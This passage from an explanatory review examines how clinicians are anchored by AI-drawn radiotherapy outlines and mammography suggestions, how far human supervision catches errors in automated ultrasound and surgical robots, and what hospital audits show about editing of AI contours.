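If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the AI has a weight of 0.5. In the experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and more under time pressure. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, but it is harmful if people still give the AI that weight when it is badly wrong.

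The formula also works for outlines, with distances in place of percentages. Suppose a physician working alone would have found the true edge, but instead starts from an AI outline 8 mm away from it and produces a final outline 5.6 mm away. The AI outline then has a weight of 5.6/8, or 0.7.

### Thirteen physicians correct a bladder outline

The most detailed test of editing comes from a hospital in Essen, Germany. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) studied patients with bladder cancer whose team took a new scan at every session and immediately adapted the treatment to it. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so a physician corrects the target outline that software carries over from an earlier scan.

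The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where two such methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. They chose 13 patches of the target's surface, from ten sessions. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. The researchers lined up the two scans at the landmark so they could copy the correct edge from the first to the second, which meant the reference did not depend on anyone's corrections to the second scan.

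They carried over each outline in three ways:

- **Contour-based:** the software deforms the outline to follow AI outlines of the bladder and rectum.
- **Hybrid:** the software uses those outlines and the brightness of the image.
- **Copy:** the software aligns the two scans and pastes the outline in unchanged.

Thirteen physicians corrected the outlines from all three methods in three sessions within three months. They worked through the outlines in random order, without knowing the method or the patient. The original scan and its outline appeared beside the new one on the screen. The physicians had up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

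The main test compared the contour-based method with the hybrid one, for each patch and each physician. The outline that started further from the truth also finished further from it in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. If the physicians had corrected both outlines fully, the starting point would not have mattered, and the figure would have been close to 50%. They did respond to the errors, making the larger change to the worse outline in 119 of the 169, but they did not change it enough.

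On average, 70% of the original error remained. The best physician left 43%, and one corrected nothing on average. The paper's abstract gives a narrower range than the full results, with physicians correcting between 16% and 50% of the error. Physicians with more than two years of outlining experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than those with under two years, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

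The researchers also merged the physicians' 13 corrected versions of each outline into a consensus, but 62% of the error remained, which was not significantly different from 70%. Merging could not cancel most of the error because the physicians had all started from the same wrong outline and their corrections tended to end on the same side of the correct one.

### How far the bladder result applies

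The researchers chose the patches because the methods disagreed there, so the experiment does not show how often such errors occur. The physicians also corrected only partly where the differences were small. Over the rest of the target's surface, the contour-based and hybrid outlines typically differed by 1.8 mm, and about 75% of the difference remained after editing. The researchers had no reference for these areas, so they could not tell which outline was more accurate.

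All three methods carried over an existing outline of the target, a process called image registration, instead of using a neural network to draw a new one. AI outlines of nearby organs guided two of them, and the copy method used no AI to move the target. Physicians may be more or less suspicious of an outline drawn by a network than of these.

Some of the partial correction may also have been reasonable. The target included tissue around the tumour that might contain too few cancer cells to see, so parts of its edge were invisible on the scan. A physician who cannot see the edge and knows the software is usually close has good reason to make a cautious change, and these physicians did not know that the researchers had picked places with large disagreements. Caution and bias would produce the same pattern in the data, and either would send the beam to the wrong place.

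The effect on the radiation dose was smaller than the effect on the outline, because radiotherapy plans add a safety margin around the target. The researchers calculated whether the tissue that the contour-based outline had wrongly left out would still receive at least 95% of the dose.

| Outline | Margin | Patches with too low a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 mm | 38% |
| Edited (consensus) | 3 mm | 23% |
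| Edited (consensus) | 5 mm | 15% |
| Edited (consensus) | 7 mm | 8% |

These percentages correspond to five, three, two and one of the 13 patches. Editing rescued two patches, and widening the margin from 3 mm to 7 mm rescued two more. The missed regions were small, typically 1.4% of the target. Errors that vary from session to session would partly cancel out over a course of treatment, but most focused ultrasound treatments have only one session.

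The wider margin exposes more healthy tissue, but it is still narrower than the margins of more than 10 mm that are usual for bladder cancer when the team does not adapt the outline at each session. Adapting the outline seems worthwhile even if physicians correct it imperfectly, as long as the margin allows for the remaining error.

### When editing helps and when it adds error

The averages from the bladder experiment give a rough idea of when editing is useful. The calculations below are illustrations, not results that Guberina and colleagues reported.

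If the AI places an edge 8 mm from its true position, 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 mm of the error remains after average editing. A 5 mm margin would not cover that, but a 7 mm margin would. In a fibroid treatment, the physician might plan to stay 10 mm inside the surface of the womb. If the software had placed that surface 8 mm too far out, the real distance to the surface after average editing would be only 4.4 mm.

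A better starting outline can matter more than a better physician to correct it. The best physician in the experiment would reduce an 8 mm error to about 3.5 mm, while an average physician who started from a 4 mm error would finish at 2.8 mm.

Editing also adds some error of its own, because people do not place an edge in exactly the same position each time. In the experiment, the corrected edges scattered around the predicted positions with a standard deviation of about 2 mm. If the AI is wrong by *a* millimetres, the break-even point follows in three steps:

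1. Without editing, the squared error is *a*².
2. With editing, the average error falls to 0.7*a*, but the scatter adds 2.02² = 4.08. The expected squared error is 0.49*a*² + 4.08.
3. Editing helps if 0.49*a*² + 4.08 is less than *a*². This requires *a*² to be more than 4.08/0.51 = 8.0, so *a* must be more than about 2.8 mm.

| AI error | Typical error after editing (root mean square) |
|---|---|
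| 1 mm | 2.1 mm |
| 2 mm | 2.5 mm |
| 2.8 mm | 2.8 mm |
| 5 mm | 4.0 mm |
| 8 mm | 6.0 mm |

On these assumptions, a physician who edits an outline that is already within 2 mm will usually make it slightly worse. The break-even point also depends on how much of the error the editor leaves, and is about 2.2 mm if 43% remains and 4.6 mm if 90% remains.

The weakest assumption is that the scatter is the same for good and bad outlines. A physician who recognises a good outline and leaves it alone adds no scatter, so the true break-even point may well be lower than 2.8 mm. Part of the measured scatter may also come from the reference.

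However, clinicians often change good outlines. In an experiment in the abstract book of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2026), six clinicians edited outlines for ten patients with rectal cancer. They believed an AI had drawn the outlines, but other clinicians had drawn them by hand. Two months later, they edited outlines for the same patients and changed only about a third as much. They attributed their editing partly to workload, mood and memory, so at least some of the changes probably had little to do with errors in the outlines.

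A physician can also delete a bad outline and start again. If drawing from scratch gave a typical error of 4 mm, then by the same formula, editing would be better than redrawing only when the AI's error was below about 4.9 mm. Nobody knows the exact error in a real patient, but a very large one is often obvious. Redrawing may then be safer than editing, although the physician has already seen the wrong outline and may still be influenced by it.

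### Planted errors in head and neck and prostate scans

OSAIRIS is an open-source AI model that outlines the healthy organs radiotherapy should spare. *OSAIRIS* (Constantinou, Hoole and Wong, 2025) describes a test called "Mystery Shopping", which checked whether clinicians would notice and correct errors in the model's output. The table also gives the time that editing saved in the same evaluation.

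| Scans | Errors removed | Errors left | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 72% | 28% | 67% (30.3 min) |
| Prostate | 81% | 19% | 36% (5.4 min) |

The percentage for these clinicians is the share of errors they removed, while the 70% for the physicians in Essen is the share of a distance that remained, so the two figures don't show that these clinicians did far better. For example, a clinician who finds three of four errors and corrects each one fully leaves 25% of the errors, while one who finds all four but moves each edge less than a third of the way leaves more than two-thirds of the distance.

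The tasks also differed. Most healthy organs have a visible edge, while the bladder target included tissue that looks normal. Planted errors can also be easier to notice than the software's own, depending on how researchers design them.

More errors remained in the head and neck outlines, where clinicians also saved more time. Two results aren't enough to show that working faster caused clinicians to miss more errors. The many small organs to check in a head and neck scan could also explain the difference.

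If the software made one serious error in every ten patients, and clinicians corrected 72% of these errors, about 3 patients in 100 would still be treated with a faulty outline. Whether this is worse than drawing by hand depends on how many serious errors clinicians make without the software. Clinicians who rated outlines without knowing who had made them did not prefer their colleagues' outlines to the AI's.

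### Which errors survive

Constantinou and colleagues found that anchoring seemed stronger for some organs than for others, and that editing time depended more on the largest gap between two contours than on the Dice score. This may be because clinicians put most of their effort into large local errors, which are easier to notice than a contour that is 3 mm too small all the way round.

Trust also affects where clinicians look. In *Implementation of delineation error detection systems in time-critical radiotherapy*, Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues (2024) watched a radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist search AI outlines of the head and neck for errors, with five minutes per task. The researchers left the jawbone out of their analysis because clinicians tend to skip it, since errors there matter less and clinicians trust AI to outline bone. Both participants preferred to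 check first where the radiation dose was high.

This is a sensible use of five minutes in radiotherapy, but in focused ultrasound, a physician who checked only the edge of the fibroid could miss a loop of bowel in the beam's path.

The same researchers tried software that showed the slices most likely to contain errors first. The two clinicians found the changed order tiring and confusing, and the technologist partly went back to checking slice by slice. In a simulation with 42 patients, the method could save time only if clinicians did not spend much longer on each slice and the hospital accepted some loss of quality.

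Research on mammograms also suggests a difference between AI errors that add something and those that leave something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44, compared with 0.47).

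The AI's false alarms did not have this effect. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The display gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. In one such case, the three marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without the AI to two with it.

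An outline could produce a similar difference, because a physician can see and question a stray blob beside the bowel, but nothing on the screen marks a missing piece of tumour. The bladder experiment mostly tested missing pieces. The researchers looked for places where the contour-based outline lay at least 5 mm inside the hybrid one, and the contour-based outline was the worse of the two in 11 of the 13 patches. The difficulty of noticing missing pieces may be one reason so much of the error remained, but the experiment included too few wrongly added pieces to tell.

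If physicians do notice tissue wrongly included in an outline more easily than tissue left out, editing would protect a fibroid patient from burns better than it would protect a cancer patient from an untreated rim of tumor. The exception would be an organ missing from the list of structures to spare, because that omission can cause a burn.

### Would it help to judge first?

Drawing an outline before seeing the AI's version might reduce the AI's influence. The best evidence on the effect of this order comes from mammography, where readers categorize each scan by how suspicious it looks.

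Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) how strongly a category on the screen can affect a reader. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
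| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped more here than in the bladder experiment, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how many errors the radiologists would have made without AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment and others and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish the size of the effect.

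A later experiment directly tested whether it matters if radiologists see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that a team in Milan led by Filippo Pesapane had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they judged first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

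Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore gave little protection, although the two figures measure slightly different mistakes and only six readers took part. Readers could drop their first answer once they saw the AI's, and apparently they often did.

This approach may work better for outlines, because the physician can do more with a first outline than keep or drop it. Software can lay it over the AI's outline and show exactly where the two differ, and the physician can then look at the scan again in those places. Averaging two independent outlines can also reduce error. If each has a typical error of 3 mm and the errors are unrelated, the midpoint between them has a typical error of about 2.1 mm. Editing the AI's outline loses this advantage, because the edited outline's error depends on the AI's.

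Editing also favours the AI, because its outline is already on the screen and every millimetre of correction takes work. Choosing a category does not have this bias, since all categories take the same effort to enter.

Drawing the outline by hand first uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. This might be acceptable for a prostate, which the radiologists planning TULSA treatments outlined by hand in under four minutes, but it would rarely be practical for all the organs of the head and neck. A hospital could instead ask the physician to draw the contour on, for example, only three slices before seeing the AI's mask. The physician could then discard or redraw the mask if the two disagreed by more than a few millimetres. None of these experiments tested such a check.

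Clicking on the target or drawing a box around it requires even less judgement from the physician before the AI outline appears. This helps the software find the right target but would do little to correct an edge that is 5 mm out, because the AI outline can anchor the physician as any other outline would.

### Warnings, confidence maps and feedback

Clinicians might rely less on wrong outlines if the software showed a confidence level for each one. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that displaying the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, as could teaching users how the system produces its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

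The results so far are mixed. In the Milan experiment, heatmaps showing which parts of the mammogram had influenced the AI roughly halved both kinds of mistake, to 17.8% and 17.2%. The readers used the heatmaps in the last of three phases, so practice may have contributed. In the ESTRO experiment, maps of uncertain areas changed neither the editing time nor the amount of editing. The clinicians did not much trust the maps and used them mainly to confirm what they already thought. However, the outlines were already good, so the maps had few errors to reveal. The clinicians thought the maps might be more useful with poor outlines.

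Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which telling people about the AI's errors and biases reduced its influence on their decisions. General training does not always prevent errors, however. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong AI advice still misled physicians who had taken a course in using AI. Feedback on a clinician's own edits may work better than a general warning. In *Detecting Automation Bias*, Doolan reports that one technologist corrected AI outlines much more after seeing an audit of their edits.

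## Tests of machines that deliver the treatment automatically

A physician can take minutes to edit an outline, but may have only seconds to notice a fault and stop the machine once it is heating or cutting tissue. Hospitals already use two such machines on the prostate, and both stay within a boundary that a doctor has approved. In a test on eight fibroid patients, software chose where to aim, but a doctor confirmed every spot. The systems described below that choose targets or movements without such confirmation have been tested only in laboratories or on animals.

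### Aquablation: a fixed plan

Aquablation uses a water jet to remove tissue from a benignly enlarged prostate so that urine can flow freely. The surgeon plans the cut on an ultrasound image, and the AquaBeam robot carries it out. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes AquaBeam as the first FDA-cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously. The plan fixes where and how deep the jet cuts, so the robot makes very few decisions during the operation. The surgeon watches the ultrasound and camera images and can stop the jet.

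The main evidence comes from the WATER trial, which Gilling, Barber and colleagues published in 2018. It randomly assigned 181 men to Aquablation or the standard operation, in which a surgeon cuts the tissue away by hand with an electrically heated loop. Six months later, symptoms had improved by about the same amount in both groups. Complications that met the trial's safety definition affected 26% of men after Aquablation and 42% after the standard operation. Among sexually active men, 10% could no longer ejaculate after Aquablation, compared with 36% after the standard operation.

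The trial compared two complete operations, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from automation. The water jet uses no heat, which may matter as much as whether a robot or a surgeon steers it. Cutting took 4 minutes with the robot and 27 by hand, but the whole operation took about as long either way (33 and 36 minutes). Most of an Aquablation operation is therefore preparation, including making the plan, and the surgeon has only about four minutes to notice a mistake in the plan while the robot carries it out.

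### TULSA: automatic control of the heat

TULSA leaves more decisions to the machine. The physician places a rod with ten small ultrasound sources in the urethra, at least 3 mm from the muscle that holds back urine, and approves an outline of the tissue to destroy. The beam is directional but not focused, and it heats a continuous region as the rod turns. According to *MR Imaging in Real Time Guiding of Therapies in Prostate Cancer*, the software controls the temperature at the rim of the treatment zone. In outline, the control works like a thermostat:

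1. The MRI scanner measures the temperature along the part of the boundary that the beam faces.
2. If the boundary is too cool, the software adds heat, for example by raising the intensity or turning the rod more slowly.
3. Once the boundary is hot enough, the rod turns towards the next part.

*MR-Guided Transurethral Ultrasound Ablation (TULSA)* gives a target temperature of about 57 °C. Each time a new temperature map arrives, the machine adjusts the ten ultrasound sources, which a person would otherwise have to do by hand after reading the temperature in front of each one. The physician watches for heat near the rectal wall, the nerves, the bladder neck and the muscle that holds back urine, and can stop the treatment. The patient is under general anaesthetic, so he cannot press a stop button as a fibroid patient can. Cooling water protects the rectal wall and 1–2 mm of tissue around the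 urethra, regardless of where the physician has drawn the treatment outline.

*Emerging and anticipated innovations in prostate cancer MRI* describes a multicentre trial in which the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood fell by at least 75% in 96% of the men. Healthy prostate tissue also produces PSA, so the fall shows that the machine destroyed most of the gland in most men, but not that it destroyed all the cancer. Severe complications, such as infections and narrowing of the urethra, affected 8% of the men, and all resolved within a year.

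Temperature control also depends on how accurately the machine measures temperature. The older MRI-guided machine that the FDA reviewed in 2004 had a temperature error of about 20%. With the same error, TULSA could measure a 20 °C rise as 16 °C and keep heating tissue that had already reached its target.

The scan at the end of treatment is also an imperfect check. *Evolving imaging methods of prostate cancer* states that it substantially understates the damage, because some of the heated tissue dies later. A physician who saw a rim of tissue that appeared to have survived and reheated it could destroy more than intended.

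### Automatic aiming in eight fibroid patients

In *Real-time and multimodality image-guided intelligent HIFU therapy for uterine fibroid*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2020) automated the aiming of focused ultrasound but not the choice of dose. Before treatment, a neural network outlined the fibroid on MRI. During treatment, the software transferred this outline to the live ultrasound image, adjusted it as the tissue moved and placed the spots to heat. A doctor confirmed the position of each spot. The software also checked for large movements three times a second, and if it found one, it paused the treatment until the image was steady.

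The spots were 5 mm apart and only in the central quarter of the outlined area. On a round slice of fibroid with a 30 mm radius, that quarter ends 15 mm from the edge, so the spots would still be inside the fibroid even if the outline were 8 mm too large all round. This caution leaves much of the fibroid without direct heating, although heat spreads beyond the spots. Clinicians elsewhere aim to cut off the blood supply to at least 60–80% of the fibroid.

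The caution was justified because the network's outlines varied in accuracy. On 40 test scans, their average Dice score was 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Ning and colleagues compared the spots the software chose in the eight treatments with those another doctor would have chosen. The comparison supports the software's choice of where to aim, but eight patients are too few to show whether it avoids rare injuries such as bowel burns.

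### Predicting the collapse of bubbles in the brain

Some treatment decisions must be made faster than any person can make them. The blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels, keeps most drugs out of the brain. Doctors can open it briefly by injecting tiny gas bubbles and making them vibrate with focused ultrasound. If the ultrasound is too strong, the bubbles collapse violently and can damage the vessels.

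Closed-loop systems measure the sound from the bubbles and adjust the pressure of the next pulse. Doctors already use such systems in patients. The Focused Ultrasound Foundation's *Method Established for Measuring and Predicting Blood-Brain Barrier Opening* describes an analysis of nearly 1,000 sonications in 23 people with brain tumours. However, an ordinary controller lowers the pressure only after it detects the sound of a bubble collapsing.

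In *Data‐Driven Feedback Identifies Focused Ultrasound Exposure Regimens for Improved Nanotheranostic Targeting*, Lee, Menezes and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech added a small neural network that predicts bubble collapse one pulse ahead. They trained it on about 54,000 recordings from 114 mice. When the network predicts a collapse, it overrides the ordinary controller, and the pressure is lowered as if the collapse had already happened. People choose where to aim and how strongly the bubbles should vibrate, and the machine sets the pressure.

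The table shows how often the team heard signs of collapse in healthy mice at a demanding setting. Each method delivered 1,048 pulses.

| Control method | Pulses with signs of collapse |
|---|---|
| Higher fixed pressure | 46 |
| Lower fixed pressure | 11 |
| Ordinary closed loop | 14 |
| Closed loop with AI prediction | 1 |

The difference is large, but each row comes from only two mice. Pulses in the same mouse are not independent, so 1,048 of them are much weaker evidence than 1,048 independent pulses would be. In rats with brain tumours, signs of collapse occurred in 11 of 4,585 pulses with the AI and 35 of 4,585 at a fixed pressure. This improvement is smaller, and the rat experiment cannot show what the prediction itself added because it did not include the ordinary closed loop.

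The sound also does not always warn of bleeding. With the ordinary closed loop, the team found small bleeds at two of eight treated sites where it had heard no collapse.

On test recordings, the network caught 807 of 861 collapses but raised 744 false alarms. The paper reports a specificity (the share of harmless pulses the network correctly left alone) of 99%, but the specificity calculated from the counts is 92.5%. The 99% is the share of the network's all-clear predictions that were right. A person would soon start to ignore that many false alarms, but software can act on every one, and each false alarm only lowers the pressure briefly.

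The limit people set still mattered a great deal. At a gentler setting, the team recorded only 3 signs of collapse in 1,800 pulses, but the gentler ultrasound also opened the barrier less. The Focused Ultrasound Foundation's *Foundation-Funded Research* says the next phase is to adapt the system for people.

### A robot that redraws the tumour

In TULSA, the software controls how much to heat but does not set the treatment boundary. A 2026 thesis from the University of Waterloo, *An AI-Assisted, Motion-Aware Robotic Framework*, describes a system that automates both. SAM2 outlines a breast tumour on ultrasound, the software fills the outline with evenly spaced points, and a robot arm targets each point in turn. If the tissue moves further than a preset distance, the system pauses, outlines the tumour again and plans a new path. While the ultrasound source fires, software compares the treated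 area with the outline and can end the treatment early if too much energy falls outside it.

The thesis tested the outlining on public breast images and the heating in laboratory experiments, not in patients. It reports "strong agreement" between simulated and measured coverage and spill-over, which makes the simulation useful for planning. This agreement does not show that coverage was high or spill-over low, since a simulation can accurately predict a poor result.

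The early stop relies on the same outline as the plan, so it can't detect errors in that outline. If SAM2 includes a strip of healthy tissue, the robot will heat the strip and the software will count it as coverage rather than spill-over. A person watching the live image could catch the error, but only by judging the edge of the tumour without relying on the outline on the screen.

### A needle with no confirmation step

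Mohan and colleagues tested automatic needle placement on a mannequin, with nobody confirming the target. A camera finds the mannequin's abdomen, and software matches it to a standard CT scan to estimate where the liver should be. A robot then scans that area with ultrasound, looks for bright round objects and inserts a needle into each one it finds. The robot stops if it presses too hard, but this doesn't prevent it from choosing the wrong target.

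The team compared two robots on a block of gel containing three foam targets, 15–20 mm wide. One robot yields slightly to keep the probe in even contact with the surface, and the other moves rigidly from point to point.

| Robot control | Successful attempts | Mean error | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 30 of 30 | 5.7 mm | 27 s |
| Rigid | 18 of 30 | 3.3 mm | 22 s |

The yielding robot is clearly better for treatment. The rigid robot looks more accurate partly because its error was calculated only from the 18 attempts that worked.

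Mohan and colleagues' figures do not support their suggestion that the system could reach tumours larger than 5 mm. They measured the error from the centre of the target, so a needle that is 5.7 mm off would miss any round tumour less than about 11 mm across. The target was also unusually easy to identify, whereas a liver contains blood vessels and other structures that can look round, and it moves with every breath.

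### Robots that choose each movement

The gallbladder experiments at Johns Hopkins left the most decisions to the machine. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to clip and cut a gallbladder's duct and artery on its own. The robot learned from about 18,000 recorded demonstrations on pig organs. A planner network uses the camera images to choose the next step every three seconds. A second network turns that instruction into movements.

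The robot completed all 17 steps on eight new pig gallbladders without human correction. The planner corrected the robot's mistakes. For example, when the clipping tool reached for both tubes at once, the planner redirected it to one. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner judged correctly whether a correction was needed 95% of the time and chose the right correction, out of 18 types, 70% of the time. A wrong choice is often harmless because the planner can try again three seconds later. Trying again can fix a missed grasp, but not a cut through the wrong tube. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK (2025)* shows a one-camera version of the system cutting the wrong tube in a simulation of the operation.

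People did help by loading clips and changing tools while the robot paused. The project page for *SRT-H* explains that they had also put the robot into bad positions on purpose and demonstrated how to recover, to produce training data.

Eight successes are also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. Long procedures are demanding because every step has to work. A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete all 17 steps only 71% of the time.

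The robot was about 41% slower than a surgeon in a small comparison. Axel Krieger, who led the research, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it slowly so that people could step in. Supervision may therefore take up some of the time that automation might save.

The organs in that test did not bleed or move with breathing. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution (2026)* tested a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits, with a surgeon ready to take over. The robot completed three of four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds under its own control. In the fourth, a safeguard stopped the arm near the limit of its joints, before the robot had touched any tissue, and the team finished by hand. The safeguards would also have stopped the robot if its instrument had strayed 5 mm from the point where it entered the body,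 but the largest error was 0.84 mm.

The robot chose its movements five times a second. In the quickest operation, it fired its hot cutting tool for about 3 seconds in total. If a surgeon took 1.5 seconds to see a mistake and react, the robot would have chosen seven more movements, and in that operation the cutting could be half finished.

### Why the approved boundary matters most

Machines are well suited to fast feedback when they can measure the result, they can correct the next action, and an unnecessary correction does little harm. Controlling bubbles and heat in focused ultrasound meets these conditions fairly well. Stopping is also simpler with ultrasound than with robotic surgery, because a physician can switch off the energy and think, while a surgeon who stops a robot halfway through a cut may have to take over at once.

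The machine cannot measure whether the boundary is right, so good feedback would make it follow a wrong boundary more closely. If a physician approved a TULSA outline that extended 5 mm into the rectal wall, the software would treat that part of the wall as target tissue that was still too cool, and add heat. Cooling water in the rectum might protect the tissue, but it could also keep the temperature reading low and cause the software to add more heat.

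Better control also increases the outline's share of the total error. Suppose the outline is typically 4 mm off, the delivery is 3 mm off and the two errors are unrelated. The total error is then √(4² + 3²) = 5 mm. If automatic control cuts the delivery error to 1 mm, the total falls only to 4.1 mm. Halving the outline error as well would reduce it to 2.2 mm. Once delivery is precise, spending another minute checking the outline may help the patient more than using a faster controller.

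The approval is also the last point at which a person has time to think. Lee and colleagues, in their review of FDA-cleared robots, note that current machines at levels 2 and 3 rely on the surgeon to review the automated actions, and they doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous ones. The experiments on editing give some reason to doubt that it is enough even for current machines. Physicians in Essen left about 70% of the error in faulty bladder outlines uncorrected, even though they were not rushing to stop a machine. A supervisor who misses an error during planning is unlikely to find it during treatment, with the approved outline still on the screen.

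The most useful safeguards are therefore those that do not depend on the target outline, such as the cooling water in TULSA. Another would be a separately drawn outline of the organs at risk, with an automatic stop if the heat reached them.

Systems that redraw the target during treatment, like the one from Waterloo, raise a further problem because no one has approved the new boundary. The software could reasonably shift an approved outline by a few millimetres to follow a breath. If the outline changes shape or grows, the machine should pause until a physician approves the new one. A pause adds little time to focused ultrasound treatment, since the tissue often needs to cool anyway.

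## Records from routine use: how often outlines are edited and what goes wrong

Hospital records show how clinicians edit AI outlines during ordinary work, rather than while researchers are measuring them in an experiment. The best records come from radiotherapy, where software can store each AI outline beside the version that staff approved. These logs show that staff usually edit less once the AI is in routine use, but on their own they can't show whether the approved outlines have become worse. Injury reports are even harder to interpret, because they rarely establish what the AI did or how many operations went well.

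### Four radiographers in Cyprus

In *Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues audited outlines for more than 400 patients at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus in 2023 and 2024. Four radiographers edited the AI's outlines of healthy organs. For each organ, the team compared the original and edited outlines using a surface Dice score, which is the share of their surfaces that lies within a set distance of each other. A score of 1 means the radiographer moved no part of the outline further than that distance.

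For 13 of 14 structures, the radiographers edited less than staff had during commissioning, the tests a hospital runs before using new software. One radiographer corrected brain outlines about as much as staff had at commissioning, and the other three corrected them less. In July 2024, the team showed the radiographers their results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average score fell from 0.95 to 0.66, meaning the share of the surface this person moved appreciably rose from about 5% to about a third.

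Feedback can change behaviour quickly. Nobody compared the outlines with an independent reference, so it is unknown whether the feedback improved them. A radiographer who has just seen a critical audit may start moving edges that were already right. Ten days of one person's work probably covers only a few patients. Two of the six researchers work for Inpictura, which makes the auditing software.

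### What staff leave alone

Two larger audits counted how often staff approved an AI outline without changing it. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,255 patients and about 40 staff in London over 18 months. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,093 outlines in Eindhoven over six months.

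| Structure | Unedited in London | Unedited in Eindhoven |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 19% | 2% |
| Heart | 34% | 7% |
| Oesophagus | 39% | 24–30% |
| Lungs | 62% | 79–84% |
| Kidneys | 69% | 75–80% |
| Spinal canal | 83% | 88–91% |
| Main treatment target | Not audited | 0.5% |

The staff in Eindhoven approved the software's outline unchanged for only one of 198 main targets, so they still controlled the most important outline. They accepted outlines of the lungs and kidneys far more often, since the edges of these organs are easy to see on CT. The two hospitals used different software, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

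These percentages include even the smallest edits. In London, staff changed 85% of bladder outlines, but the average surface Dice score was 0.98 at a tolerance of 3 mm, meaning that about 98% of the original and final surfaces lay within 3 mm of each other.

During the London audit, the share of unedited outlines rose from 21.5% to 40%. Part of the rise occurred because the hospital had changed its rules for outlining the top of the thigh bone to match the software, and the manufacturer had improved its outline of the heart. When the organs affected by such changes are excluded, the share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, while the average surface Dice score stayed about the same. The edits that staff stopped making therefore seem to have been mostly small ones, under 3 mm.

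The staff said they had stopped correcting parts of the outlines that would not affect the treatment plan, and that the AI had made everyone follow the guidelines more closely. Mason and colleagues think the drop in editing was probably due to a mixture of automation bias and deliberate choice. Most of the drop happened in the first two months, and editing then levelled off. This pattern fits staff learning which edits matter somewhat better than it fits a continuing decline in attention.

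Members of one team can differ a good deal in how much they edit. *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024) charted how much five dosimetrists, the staff who plan radiation doses, edited automated outlines for 500 head and neck patients. Editing fell over time in 27 of the 150 charts (18%), and one dosimetrist edited more than the others across all the organs. A department that looks only at its average could easily miss one person who has stopped checking.

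### The first 30 patients at UCLA

A study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also checked the approved outlines against experts. In *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*, Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) trained a network on MRI scans from 75 patients to outline the organs around the target in pelvic radiotherapy. They then logged the first 30 patients for whom planners used it.

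An experienced planner reviewed the final outlines of all 30 patients and graded each error by how likely it was to change the radiation dose enough to matter. The planner found four faulty slices, in two patients, and graded the risk from all four as low. This suggests that serious errors are not common, but 30 patients are too few to rule out rare ones. If one patient in ten had a serious error, there would be a 4% chance of finding none in 30.

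The researchers also asked three experts to outline 20 patients from scratch. Ten were treated before the hospital introduced the AI and ten afterwards, and the experts did not know which were which. The table gives the Dice score between the experts' consensus and the outlines the hospital had used.

| Organ | Slices left unedited | Match with experts before AI | Match with experts after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
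| Right femoral head | 96% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 95% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 60% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 68% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The results for the rectum are the most concerning. In earlier tests, the network had been less accurate on the rectum (a median Dice score of 0.87) than on the bladder (0.93), yet the planners left more of its rectum slices unedited. The rectum was also the only organ whose match with the experts got worse, although the drop was not statistically significant and, with ten patients in each group, may be due to chance.

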